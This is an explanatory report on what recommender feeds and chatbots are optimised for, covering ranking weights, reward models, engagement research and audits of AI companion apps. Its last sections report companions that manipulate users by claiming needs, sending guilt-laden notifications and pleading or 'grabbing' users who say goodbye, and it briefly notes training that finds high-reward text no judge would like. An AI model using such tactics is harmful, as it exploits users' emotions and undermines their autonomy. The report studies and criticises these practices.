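# What persuasive and engagement-driven AI systems should optimise for: engagement, dignity, autonomy and wellbeing

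## What is an optimisation target, and how does an AI system pursue one?

An optimisation target is the measured quantity that engineers build or train a system to maximise. A video site's target may be the number of minutes a visitor is likely to watch, and a chatbot's may be a score that represents how much people liked its answers.

A recommender system chooses and orders the items a person sees, usually by predicting the person's reactions. The feeds of Facebook, TikTok and YouTube work this way. A chatbot writes replies in a conversation. Chatbots that people use as friends, partners or confidants are usually called AI companions. A company can judge either kind of system by engagement, meaning observable use such as clicks, replies, watch time, session length and return visits. It can also aim a system at persuasion, which is the attempt to change what people believe, want or do by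 communicating with them. A developer can measure persuasion by asking people for their opinion before and after a conversation.

### How a feed ranks posts

*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a guide by a working group of recommender specialists, divides the work of a feed into four stages. The platform first removes items that break its rules. A quick search that takes little computation then narrows the rest, sometimes billions of items, to a pool of candidates. A ranking model scores every candidate. A last pass reorders the list for variety, so that one prolific author does not fill the screen.

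The target is part of the ranking stage, where a model estimates how likely the user is to like each candidate post, comment on it, share it and so on. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, explains in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) that most large platforms make these estimates in much the same way, by looking at how similar users reacted to similar posts. He estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of reactions to more than half a million videos.

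The system then multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the products and sorts the candidates by the total:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment) + …

For example, a reader might have a 10% chance of liking post A and a 2% chance of commenting on it. For post B, the chance of each might be 5%.

| Weight of a like | Weight of a comment | Score of post A | Score of post B | Shown first |
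| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 15 | 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40 | 0.05 + 0.75 = 0.80 | B |
| 1 | 1 | 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12 | 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 | A |

The reader and the predictions are the same in both rows. Only the weight of a comment differs, and that determines which post comes first. The order flips when a comment counts for about 1.67 likes, so an engineer who raises the weight from 1.5 to 2 changes the top of the feed without learning anything new about the reader. The prediction model is trained to be accurate, but accurate predictions don't determine which post should come first, so choosing the weights means choosing what counts as good.

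Narayanan pieced together Facebook's formula from internal documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked. In the 2018 version, a reshare counted 30 times as much as a like. The company later found that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation, and in 2020 it cut the weight on reshares to 1.5 but left the weight on comments high.

The social network X, formerly Twitter, publishes its ranking code. The description X (2026) issued with its May release lists fifteen predicted reactions and gives negative weights to blocks, mutes and reports, which push a post down. X released the working values on August 13, according to Antipov's Russian article *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like", 2026). A like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, a copied link 20 and a report −234.

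The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weights multiply the predicted chance that a viewer will like or report a post, not the number of likes or reports it already has. Some readers missed this, divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are also very rare. If the predicted chance of a report is one in 10,000, the report term lowers the score by 0.0234, about as much as a 4.7% chance of a like would raise it. A weight therefore reflects both how much an action is judged to matter and how rarely people take it. This slightly weakens the idea that weights are values, but somebody still decided how much a likely report should lower a post's score.

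X adjusts the sum after calculating it. In the August code, it multiplied the score of an author's second post by 0.625, and the scores of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow by 0.75. X also keeps changing the numbers. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a reading of the December 2026 release by a commentator, Mick, traced the weight on "not interested" from minus 43.2 in August to minus 55.72. Some other platforms have no such list of weights to publish, because they train a neural network to produce the score directly. As Moehring and colleagues describe, someone still makes the value judgement before training, by writing rules that assign a value to each kind of past behaviour, and the network learns from those labels.

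### How a chatbot gets its target

A chatbot composes its answer a word or part of a word at a time rather than sorting existing posts, and developers apply the optimisation target earlier, when they train it. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. This makes it fluent but not yet a good assistant, so developers usually add a stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback, which works roughly as follows.

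1. The model writes two or more answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. Often another AI model, working from written instructions, does the picking instead.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on a large number of these comparisons. It takes in a request and an answer and puts out a single number, the predicted reward.
3. The chatbot answers new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and a training algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely.

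The usual way to turn comparisons into numbers is to treat the gap between two rewards as a forecast of the judge's choice. If the answers have rewards r₁ and r₂, then

chance that the judge prefers the first answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If two replies have equal rewards, the reward model forecasts a 50% chance that a judge will prefer either one. A reply with a one-point lead has a 73% chance, and one with a two-point lead has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model until its forecasts fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. When developers then train the chatbot on these rewards, they commonly add a penalty for straying too far from the original chatbot, because training otherwise tends to find strange text that earns a high reward but that no judge would like.

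Some methods drop the separate reward model and adjust the chatbot directly from the comparisons. For mathematics and programming, developers can often reward answers that pass an automatic check, without using a judge.

The value judgement is harder to see here than in a feed, because nobody writes down how much warmth should count relative to accuracy. The balance is implicit in thousands of choices by the judges, so it depends on who they were and what instructions they had. If judges tend to pick the friendlier of two equally accurate answers, friendliness raises the reward. A developer could also use the same method without judges' opinions of the answers, training instead on predicted session length or on how far people's opinions moved.

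### The company's aim, the team's metric and the code

People who say that a company "optimises for engagement" can mean three different things. They may mean the company's aim, such as revenue, growth or a stated mission. They may mean the metrics managers use to judge product teams, such as the change in daily users caused by a new feature. Or they may mean a quantity in the ranking or training code, such as the weighted sum of predicted reactions or the output of a reward model.

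*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which grew out of a workshop of platform staff and academics, divides the team level into launch decisions and longer-term reviews. To decide whether to launch a feature, a platform typically runs an experiment for one or two weeks. To judge a team's work over six to twelve months, it compares ordinary users with a group who never received the new features.

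The length of an experiment can change its result. Narayanan reports that when Facebook showed people more notifications, engagement rose in the short term but fell over a year. A two-week experiment would have favoured the change, even though it would have hurt a company that cared about next year's audience.

Only the quantity in the code directly affects what a given reader sees at a given moment. The team metric has a slower effect, because the team uses it to choose which changes to the code to keep. In early 2021 Facebook had a model that could identify posts that users had described in surveys as "bad for the world". The first working version suppressed objectionable posts, but people opened the app less often, so the company deployed a weaker one. App visits did not have to appear in the ranking code to shape the feed. Similarly, if a company trains several versions of a chatbot on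 judgements of quality and then releases whichever brings users back most often, return visits are part of the target, whatever the reward model measures.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Nobody can measure how much each post serves the company's aim or the user's good, but a system can record clicks and viewing time for every item a person sees. Engineers therefore write a proxy into the code, a measurable stand-in for something valued that they cannot measure directly.

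The choice of proxy has changed a good deal since the 1990s. One of the earliest recommender systems, GroupLens, asked readers of online discussion groups to rate each post with a single keystroke, according to the Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, an account of a 2020 workshop. Netflix started out with star ratings and in 2006 offered a million-dollar prize for better predictions of them. But it was hard to get people to rate everything they read or watched, so designers turned to clicks and purchases, and by the mid-2000s Google News was using readers' click histories to choose stories for them.

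When YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them, misleading or sexualised thumbnails spread across the site. In 2012 it switched to a combination of clicks and watch time. Cunningham and colleagues note that clicks fell at first, but more people kept coming back in the long run. Data on viewing was also plentiful. YouTube researchers wrote in 2016 that they trained on completed views rather than survey answers or the thumbs-up button because completed views were orders of magnitude more numerous. However, the amount of data is little evidence of whether a finished video was worth the time.

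Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure that becomes a target stops measuring well. Clicks were fair evidence of interest until platforms began using them to decide what millions of people saw. Publishers then learned to write headlines that attracted clicks but disappointed readers.

One cause is that people adapt to the measure. X gives weight to predicted replies, so some authors use their posts to fish for replies. By Mick's reading, X now labels such posts and has written a rule that gives their predicted replies no weight. However, one switch is missing from the public code, and Mick could not confirm that the rule is live. If it is, X has corrected one proxy with another, because the label is itself a guess about which authors are fishing for replies.

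Goodhart's law can apply even when nobody is trying to game the measure. Suppose predicted watch time tracks what a viewer values fairly well, with errors in both directions. A feed that shows the top 35 of several thousand candidates will include a disproportionate number of posts whose value the prediction overestimates. Searching harder turns up more of these overestimates. A chatbot's training searches through possible texts, which far outnumber the posts in any feed's pool, so developers add the penalty for straying from the original model.

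None of this makes proxies useless. YouTube's second proxy seems to have been better than its first, at least for keeping an audience.

### What the measure stands in for

The obvious choice is for a proxy to represent what the user wants, but "wants" can refer to three kinds of preference. A revealed preference is inferred from what a person does. A stated preference is what they say they want when asked. A reflective preference is what they would want after informed and unhurried thought. For example, a person might watch political quarrels until one in the morning, say in a survey that they want to see none, and decide on a calm afternoon that they would like about half an hour of politics before dinner. All three are in some sense that person's preferences, and each would produce a different feed.

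Platforms have much more evidence about some of these preferences than others. Clicks and viewing time provide plenty of data on revealed preferences, but the meaning of such behaviour is often unclear. People comment on posts that infuriate them as well as posts they enjoy, for example. Surveys and settings record stated preferences, but people who run recommender systems told Partnership on AI that only one or two per cent of users ever adjust a control. Platforms have no direct record of reflective preferences, yet these are close to what Moehring and colleagues want platforms to serve, which they call "long-term user value" and define by people's deliberative, forward-looking preferences and aspirations. It therefore matters a great deal how far clicks reflect considered choice rather than impulse.

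A target might also be based on something other than preference. Wellbeing is how well a life goes for the person who lives it, and philosophers disagree about whether it consists of feeling good, getting what one wants or something else. Autonomy means governing one's life by one's own beliefs, desires and choices, and a system could undermine it while leaving people content. Dignity is the worth that every person has as a person. It must be respected and cannot be traded for other goods, so it is hard to include in any formula that adds up weighted terms.

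## Why does maximising engagement fail to give people what they want?

Ranking by engagement assumes that revealed preferences show what people really want. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare this to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips because a guest finished it. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loved the chips or was hoping someone would take them away.

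Suppose that after each item, a user has a 90% chance of continuing to another on feed A, and a 50% chance on feed B. The average session is then 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 items on A and 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 on B. Suppose also that an item on A is worth slightly less to the user than whatever else they could be doing, while an item on B is worth much more.

| | Chance of staying after each item | Average items per session | Value of each item | Total value |
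| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feed A | 0.9 | 10 | −0.1 | −1 |
| Feed B | 0.5 | 2 | +2 | +4 |

A company that compares session lengths will pick A, although the user is better off with B. This can only happen if people sometimes keep scrolling without judging that it is worth their time.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg and colleagues model the user as two decision-makers. An impulsive self reacts to the item on the screen. If the item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one without deciding anything. Otherwise a reflective self takes over, looks ahead and chooses whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and Kleinberg and colleagues count only its preferences as what the user really wants. Four quantities describe the situation:

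- **Value (v)** is what an average item is worth to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- **The outside option (W)** is what the user would get from spending the same time elsewhere.
- **Span (q)** is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- **Moreishness (p)** is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self.

A session has two phases. In the first, the reflective self is still getting something out of the feed. This lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each brings a net benefit of v − W. Then the reflective self has had enough, but the user can't leave until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. That adds p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W in lost time. So:

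session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Moreishness lengthens the session and reduces the benefit. Here are some worked cases with W = 1:

| Feed | v | q | p | Session length | Net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Holds interest for longer | 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| More moreish | 3 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
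| More moreish still | 3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Padded out | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 2 |

The second and third feeds both raise the average session from two items to five. One more than doubles the user's benefit and the other removes three-quarters of it, but a platform that records only session length can't tell which has happened. This is true even if the platform cares only about users' happiness and not about advertising revenue. Kleinberg and colleagues assume such a platform to show that the problem doesn't depend on greed.

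If the platform keeps making the feed more moreish, sessions lengthen until p reaches 0.8, where the visit is worth nothing to the user. Beyond that point the reflective self expects a loss and stops opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when moreishness is the only thing a platform can change, maximising engagement always reduces the user's benefit to zero. They suggest that this is why people who delete their accounts are often among the heaviest users. Only a user who doesn't foresee how the session will go would open feed A, since its total is −1.

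The padded feed involves no impulse. It is like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging feed is worse for the user than the best available one, then it is more moreish, or it has a longer span and a lower value.

Engagement works well as a target when no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value, because the most engaging feed is then close to the best one. For example, if moreishness never exceeds 0.05, values stay within 0.1 of 3, and the best feed holds people for ten items, the most engaging feed gives the user at most about 2.2 points less benefit than the best feed, out of roughly 20. Moreishness isn't always bad either, since gripping posts may also be more enjoyable. If value rises from 3 to 4 as moreishness rises from 0 to 0.5, with q still at 0.5, the user's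 benefit rises from 4 to 5. How well engagement works as a target is therefore an empirical question about the platform's content.

### What Twitter users said about their feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared what Twitter's ranking selected with what its users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the engagement ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all of these in random order, reporting the emotions each tweet expressed, how it made them feel, whether it was hostile to the other political side, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

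The chronological feed is the baseline because it reflects people's own choices of whom to follow. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores typically vary between people.

| Outcome | Engagement feed compared with chronological feed |
| --- | --- |
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anxiety expressed in tweets | +0.23 |
| Sadness expressed in tweets | +0.22 |
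| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Wanting to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

Among political tweets alone, the difference in expressed anger was 0.75. Readers also had a lower opinion of their political opponents after reading the engagement feed's tweets.

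The last two rows matter most here. Overall, people liked the engagement feed's tweets very slightly more than the chronological ones, so the audit doesn't show that engagement ranking failed in general. It failed on politics, where it picked tweets that people were less keen to see. This fits the idea that whether engagement ranking gives people what they want depends on the content.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets they had most wanted to see. It contained less anger, sadness, anxiety and hostility than the engagement feed. But nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, and tweets from political opponents became rarer. A feed that follows stated preferences could therefore be calmer but more one-sided. When the researchers broke ties in favour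 of tweets without hostility, they greatly reduced hostile content without making the feed more one-sided.

This part of the audit was exploratory and had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement ranking, so the pool may not have included civil tweets from opponents. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall. A quick "yes" to a survey question also falls short of a considered preference, partly because people don't have to give anything up to say yes. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) describes a stricter method, in which young adults divide a fixed budget of coins among kinds of post, so asking for more of one kind means asking for less of another.

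### How much use is unwanted

People can also regret how much time they spend, whatever they think of individual posts. The economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tried to measure this in a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults, reported in *Digital Addiction* (2021). They define addiction as habit formation, where using an app today increases the desire to use it tomorrow, combined with a self-control problem, where people use it more than they would have chosen in advance. An app on participants' phones recorded the time they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

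To test for habit, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, the group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes a day less.

To test for self-control problems, researchers gave a random group a tool for setting daily time limits on each app, which people mostly couldn't override on the spot. Although nobody was paid to use it, 78% set limits that constrained them, and the group's average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. People who were already spending as long as they wanted on their apps would have had no reason to set such limits.

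The often-quoted estimate from this work, that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, is larger than the 16% or the 22 minutes would suggest. Allcott and colleagues assumed that the limits removed self-control problems entirely, which is cautious, because if the limits removed only part of the problem, the full effect would be larger. They then added the effect of habit. An unwanted half-hour today makes people want to use the app more tomorrow, which leads to more unwanted use, and so on. In their model, this brings the long-run total to 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use.

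More than half of the 48 minutes therefore comes from the model rather than from direct observation, and depends on assumptions about how quickly habits fade and how demand responds. The participants volunteered through Facebook and Instagram advertisements early in the coronavirus pandemic. Reweighting them to look more like the American population made the estimate larger. The total also includes web browsing, so "social media" describes it only loosely. The 22-minute figure is better supported, and it is enough to show that people use these apps a good deal more than they want to.

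The excess varied widely around the average. *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), estimates that it was less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than an hour for another 32%. Unwanted use also did not necessarily mean unhappiness. The group paid to cut down reported better concentration and less distraction, but showed no statistically significant change in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression.

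The experiment is also relevant to feed A. Participants who received neither treatment repeatedly underestimated how much they would use the apps, but only by about six minutes a day, or 4%, on average.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

One remedy is to choose a better kind of engagement, as Facebook tried to do in 2018. That January its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company would favour interaction with friends and family over passive viewing, which research had linked to lower wellbeing. In *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing*, Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, described the aim as a feed "more about connecting with people and less about consuming media in isolation". Zuckerberg expected people to spend less time on the site. At the end of the month, Fortune's *People spend less time on Facebook after news feed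 changes* (2018) reported a fall of roughly 5%.

The company also wanted to keep people using Facebook. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes internal documents, obtained by the Wall Street Journal, showing that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and that staff feared people would eventually leave. The new measure, "meaningful social interactions", gave reshares the heavy weight mentioned earlier. It also gave a significant comment or message 30 points, compared with one for a like and five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

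Facebook's own tests in August 2018 showed that the change had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users. Posts from close connections were also more trustworthy and more meaningful to users than posts from distant acquaintances. But when Facebook surveyed its users that summer, many said their feeds had got worse.

Publishers and politicians had noticed which posts spread under Facebook's new ranking. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about the success of one of his company's posts, a list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying. It had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. In Poland, one political party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative.

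Facebook's data scientists proposed several fixes, including an end to boosting posts predicted to draw comments or shares further down a chain of reshares. The company made this change for political and health content in the spring of 2020. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend the change if it meant a material loss of meaningful social interactions. In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares for political posts.

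This is weaker evidence than an experiment. BuzzFeed had lost traffic and, like the parties, had an interest in blaming the ranking. Facebook also pointed out that American partisan divisions had been growing for decades before it existed. But the company's internal surveys and memos support the same conclusion. Facebook had accepted a loss of viewing time in pursuit of something that sounded closer to wellbeing, but its new measure still counted behaviour. A comment earned 30 points whether it was a condolence or an insult, and producers then made more of whatever earned points. Kleinberg and colleagues' model assumes a fixed supply of content, so it leaves out this response by producers, which in practice could widen the gap between engagement and benefit over time.

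### A sleep reminder that increased late-night use

Another remedy is to keep the ranking as it is and add something that encourages restraint. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses an attempt by one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users. In spring 2022 the platform had 28 celebrities record short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For a randomly chosen tenth of users, the ranking system added a small bonus to these videos' scores between one and five in the morning, until the user had received one of the videos. The campaign changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos in a typical user's daily feed.

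Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign week, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the group with the boosted reminders, and total use was 2.18% higher. Total use stayed higher for about six weeks after the campaign, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

Their explanation is that the recommender learned from the reminders. It had rarely shown some users celebrity videos, so it had little data on whether those users liked them. When a user reacted to a reminder, the system updated its estimate of that user's tastes. After the campaign, feeds had a larger share of games, anime and sports, which tended to appeal to the same people as celebrity videos, and a smaller share of news, music and books. Live-stream viewing, which the short-video ranking does not control, did not change.

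The reminders might instead have acted as advertisements for celebrity content. Luo and colleagues argue against this, noting that users became more likely to watch what the feed offered in almost every category, not particularly in those close to celebrity entertainment. But they cannot rule out that the celebrities made people fonder of the app in general. In another test, they expected the biggest shift towards celebrity content among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of it. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The increase in use is well established, but the account of how the recommender caused it is a plausible inference.

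Luo and colleagues describe the new feeds as better matched to users' tastes, but they did not measure whether users were better off. Usage alone cannot show this, because the new feeds could be like either the second or the third feed in the table above. The extra viewing was mostly between one and five in the morning, which is some reason to suspect the third.

### The case for engagement

Engineers still have good reasons to rank by engagement. Engagement data are abundant, whereas survey answers are scarce and hard to predict. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions of survey answers typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the real answers. In experiments, users with engagement-ranked feeds also consistently return more over the long run than users with chronological feeds, according to *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023).

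Engagement is also fairly hard to fake at scale, though this gives only limited protection. Any publisher can call its videos informative, but getting millions of real people to watch them to the end is much harder. Yet Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 finding that people outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular Facebook pages for African American, Christian and Native American audiences. They mainly reposted copied material that had already done well, which required no fake clicks.

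Respect for choice also matters, because a company that overrules what people do in favour of what it believes is good for them takes on a power that many of them would not want it to have. And what people choose is often good for them. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues in which personalised rankings left consumers substantially better off than a list of bestsellers, though some gained much more than others. Even Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems explain only about a third of use.

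Kleinberg and colleagues' model is compatible with most of this, but it weakens the conclusion. More data on session length make the estimate of the total more precise, but don't show how much of it comes from span and how much from moreishness. Return visits are better evidence, because the reflective self decides whether to open the app. But in the model, people keep coming back as long as a visit has any value to them. Retention therefore shows that a feed is better than no feed, but not that it is as good as others the company could have offered. The evidence on habit weakens the conclusion further, since some return visits result from earlier use.

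The argument that people choose what they engage with has a similar gap, because setting a time limit is also a choice. Users could in principle teach the system what they want by not clicking on things they will regret. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) analyses this as a game between a user and an engagement-maximising algorithm. Users who look far enough ahead can steer the algorithm towards what they prefer after a limited period of effort. Users who don't look as far ahead give in to tempting content, and the algorithm keeps supplying it. Relying on users to teach the system therefore works worst for the people with the biggest self-control problems.

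Kleinberg and colleagues would still use engagement data, but they suggest using the scarce survey answers to check whether changes that lengthen sessions also make people more satisfied, and relying less on engagement where they don't. A platform could also insert a pause into the feed. If many people leave at the pause, the content was probably keeping them there after they had stopped wanting it.

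## How are AI companions designed to engage the emotions?

A feed engages people mainly by choosing what to show next, while a companion app also offers a relationship. People tend to answer, comfort and return to someone they feel close to. Designers build some of the emotional appeal directly into screens, prices and notifications. The rest comes from the text a language model generates, which developers shape through training and written descriptions of the character's personality.

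### An audit of five apps

*Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort et al., 2026) examined five of the most widely used companion apps, Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi, as they stood in November 2025. A researcher followed the same script on each app and recorded the screen. In the first round, the researcher opened an account and created a character. In the second, they went through every part of the free app and sent a few messages. In the third, they bought in-app currency and a subscription, tried the paid features and went through the steps for cancelling. They also stayed away from the app for 4 hours and for 25 hours to see what notifications it would send.

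The whole team annotated the first round, which gave them a shared understanding of the questions. For the later rounds, two researchers annotated each app independently and then met to match their notes. They counted a dark pattern wherever the interface distorted information or choices in a way that benefited the designer and disadvantaged the user, whether or not anyone intended it.

| App | Dark patterns in information | Dark patterns in choices | Other dark patterns | Humanlike design | Stereotypes and erotica |
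| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HiWaifu | 14 | 21 | 18 | 19 | 3 |
| Linky | 14 | 20 | 25 | 18 | 33 |
| Nomi | 15 | 22 | 13 | 25 | 4 |
| Paradot | 18 | 13 | 20 | 58 | 13 |
| Replika | 26 | 24 | 13 | 51 | 2 |
| Total | 87 | 100 | 89 | 171 | 55 |

Of the 87 dark patterns in how the apps presented information, 28 left out something the user needed to know and 26 were unclear. Another 18 were misleading, such as claims that a character had "infinite" memory. The rest delayed important information (8) or were false (7). Among the 100 that concerned choices, 53 made one option more prominent than another, for example with a large "subscribe" button and a tiny "X" to decline. The "other" column includes pop-up advertisements and rewards for inviting friends. Annotators disagreed about 12% of these cases, twice the average rate, often because they weren't sure whether something was a dark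 pattern or ordinary marketing.

These counts cover only what appeared on screen, and annotators had more to count in apps with more screens. The audit didn't measure how users responded, and many of the patterns, like the oversized button, are common in all kinds of apps. The 171 cases of humanlike design are more specific to companions. Rauh and colleagues traced 84 of them to generated text or images and 67 to the interface itself, and couldn't tell for the other 20, so a good part of the humanlike design doesn't depend on what the model writes.

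### The features and the responses they rely on

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun a romantic relationship with a chatbot between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen of them also shared excerpts from their chats.

Companion apps give their characters **a name, a face and a voice**, relying on people's readiness to treat whatever looks and talks like a person as one. Replika shows its character as an animated figure in a room that the user can furnish. One of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees had decided to leave the app Kindroid, but went back because its characters could wave and move their mouths as they talked.

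**Claiming feelings and needs** lets a companion appeal to the user's sympathy and sense of responsibility. Such claims were the most common humanlike design in the audit, with 61 cases. In Chen and Hiniker's study, a student told his companion that he was tired of studying. The companion asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he dropped his complaint to ask about this worry.

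**Memory** makes people feel known. Another interviewee said that when her companion mentioned a small detail from days before, she felt that it genuinely cared. Some apps also charge for access to these memories. Paradot displayed a message that it was creating memories, then showed an offer to upgrade when the researcher tried to read them.

**Self-disclosure** usually builds closeness gradually, as one person reveals a little and the other either reciprocates or holds back. Replika imitates this with a "diary" of what the character supposedly did and thought, and some entries seem to invite the user to confide in return. But the apps often skipped the gradual build-up. Rauh and colleagues saw expressions of vulnerability and longing from the start of conversations, and Chen and Hiniker describe companions that kept increasing the intimacy, in one case to something like a marriage proposal.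 Replies also tended to end with a question, which makes it awkward to stop. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which each validating reply encourages the next exchange.

**Messages during an absence** make users feel missed, or guilty. All five apps in the audit nudged people to return regularly, through rewards, notifications or expressions of worry. Linky sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them sexually suggestive, and turning them off meant changing at least four settings across two screens. One of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees was visiting her boyfriend when her companion began sending notifications asking why she was with someone else.

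**Levels, rewards and paid intimacy** rely on users' wish to make progress and not to waste what they have already put in. Linky, Paradot and Replika assign the relationship a level, and higher levels unlock features such as more "intimacy". All three also give users in-app currency for their first visit of the day. Replika shows the companion's figure behind its subscription screens and has it express pleasure when the user buys something for it. An interviewee who used a different app found that arguments with her companion quickly used up her free daily messages, so she might have to pay to make up with it. There is no evidence that the company planned the arguments, but it earned money from them because of how it charged for messages.

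### What happens when a user says goodbye

Rauh and colleagues also told each companion that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's reply included "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply". Linky and Replika expressed concern and asked for a reason. HiWaifu's reply was slightly reproachful but ended with the character walking away, and Paradot replied only with a picture of a blank-faced character. There was only one reply per app, so the test doesn't show how often each app resists a user's leaving.

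In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how companions on six apps respond when a user says goodbye. They said goodbye after four exchanges and collected 200 replies from each app. On average, 37.4% of the replies from five of the apps used at least one manipulative tactic. The share was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Most often, the companion suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Companions also claimed to be hurt or neglected, pressed for an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, described physically holding the user back, or ignored the goodbye.

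The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on mental wellness, produced no such replies. One app isn't enough to tell whether that focus made the difference, but it does show that a companion app can let users leave. The researchers wrote the users' messages in these chats, so the percentages may not hold for people who have used an app for a long time.

De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect by having 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave each person one of six replies at random, and they could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a short exchange ending in one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

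| Jessie's reply | Average extra time | Average extra messages | Intention to quit, out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral: a kind goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Teaser: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint: grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Pressure: complains of getting no answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| Too soon: "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
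| Neglect: "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

(The neutral reply in the later experiment was plainer: "Okay. That's all for now".)

The study's headline figure, that manipulative farewells raise engagement "by up to 14x", refers to the number of messages. The baseline was very low, at about one further message for every four people after the neutral reply. Time spent rose about sixfold, which amounts to 82 seconds.

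Participants also reported how they had felt when they read the reply. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the teaser. Anger was associated with more messages and words but not more time, which is consistent with short, annoyed retorts. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the increase. These findings rely on what people said afterwards about their feelings, so they are weaker evidence than the randomised comparison of times. But a further experiment with 1,160 people supports these findings. The teaser raised average curiosity from about 51 to 68 out of 100 and left enjoyment at about 57. It worked equally well after five or fifteen minutes of conversation.

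Much of the extra engagement came from people trying to leave without being rude. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in about three-quarters of them the person said again that they were leaving. Polite replies came from 43% of the participants, including one who offered to come back after eight in the evening.

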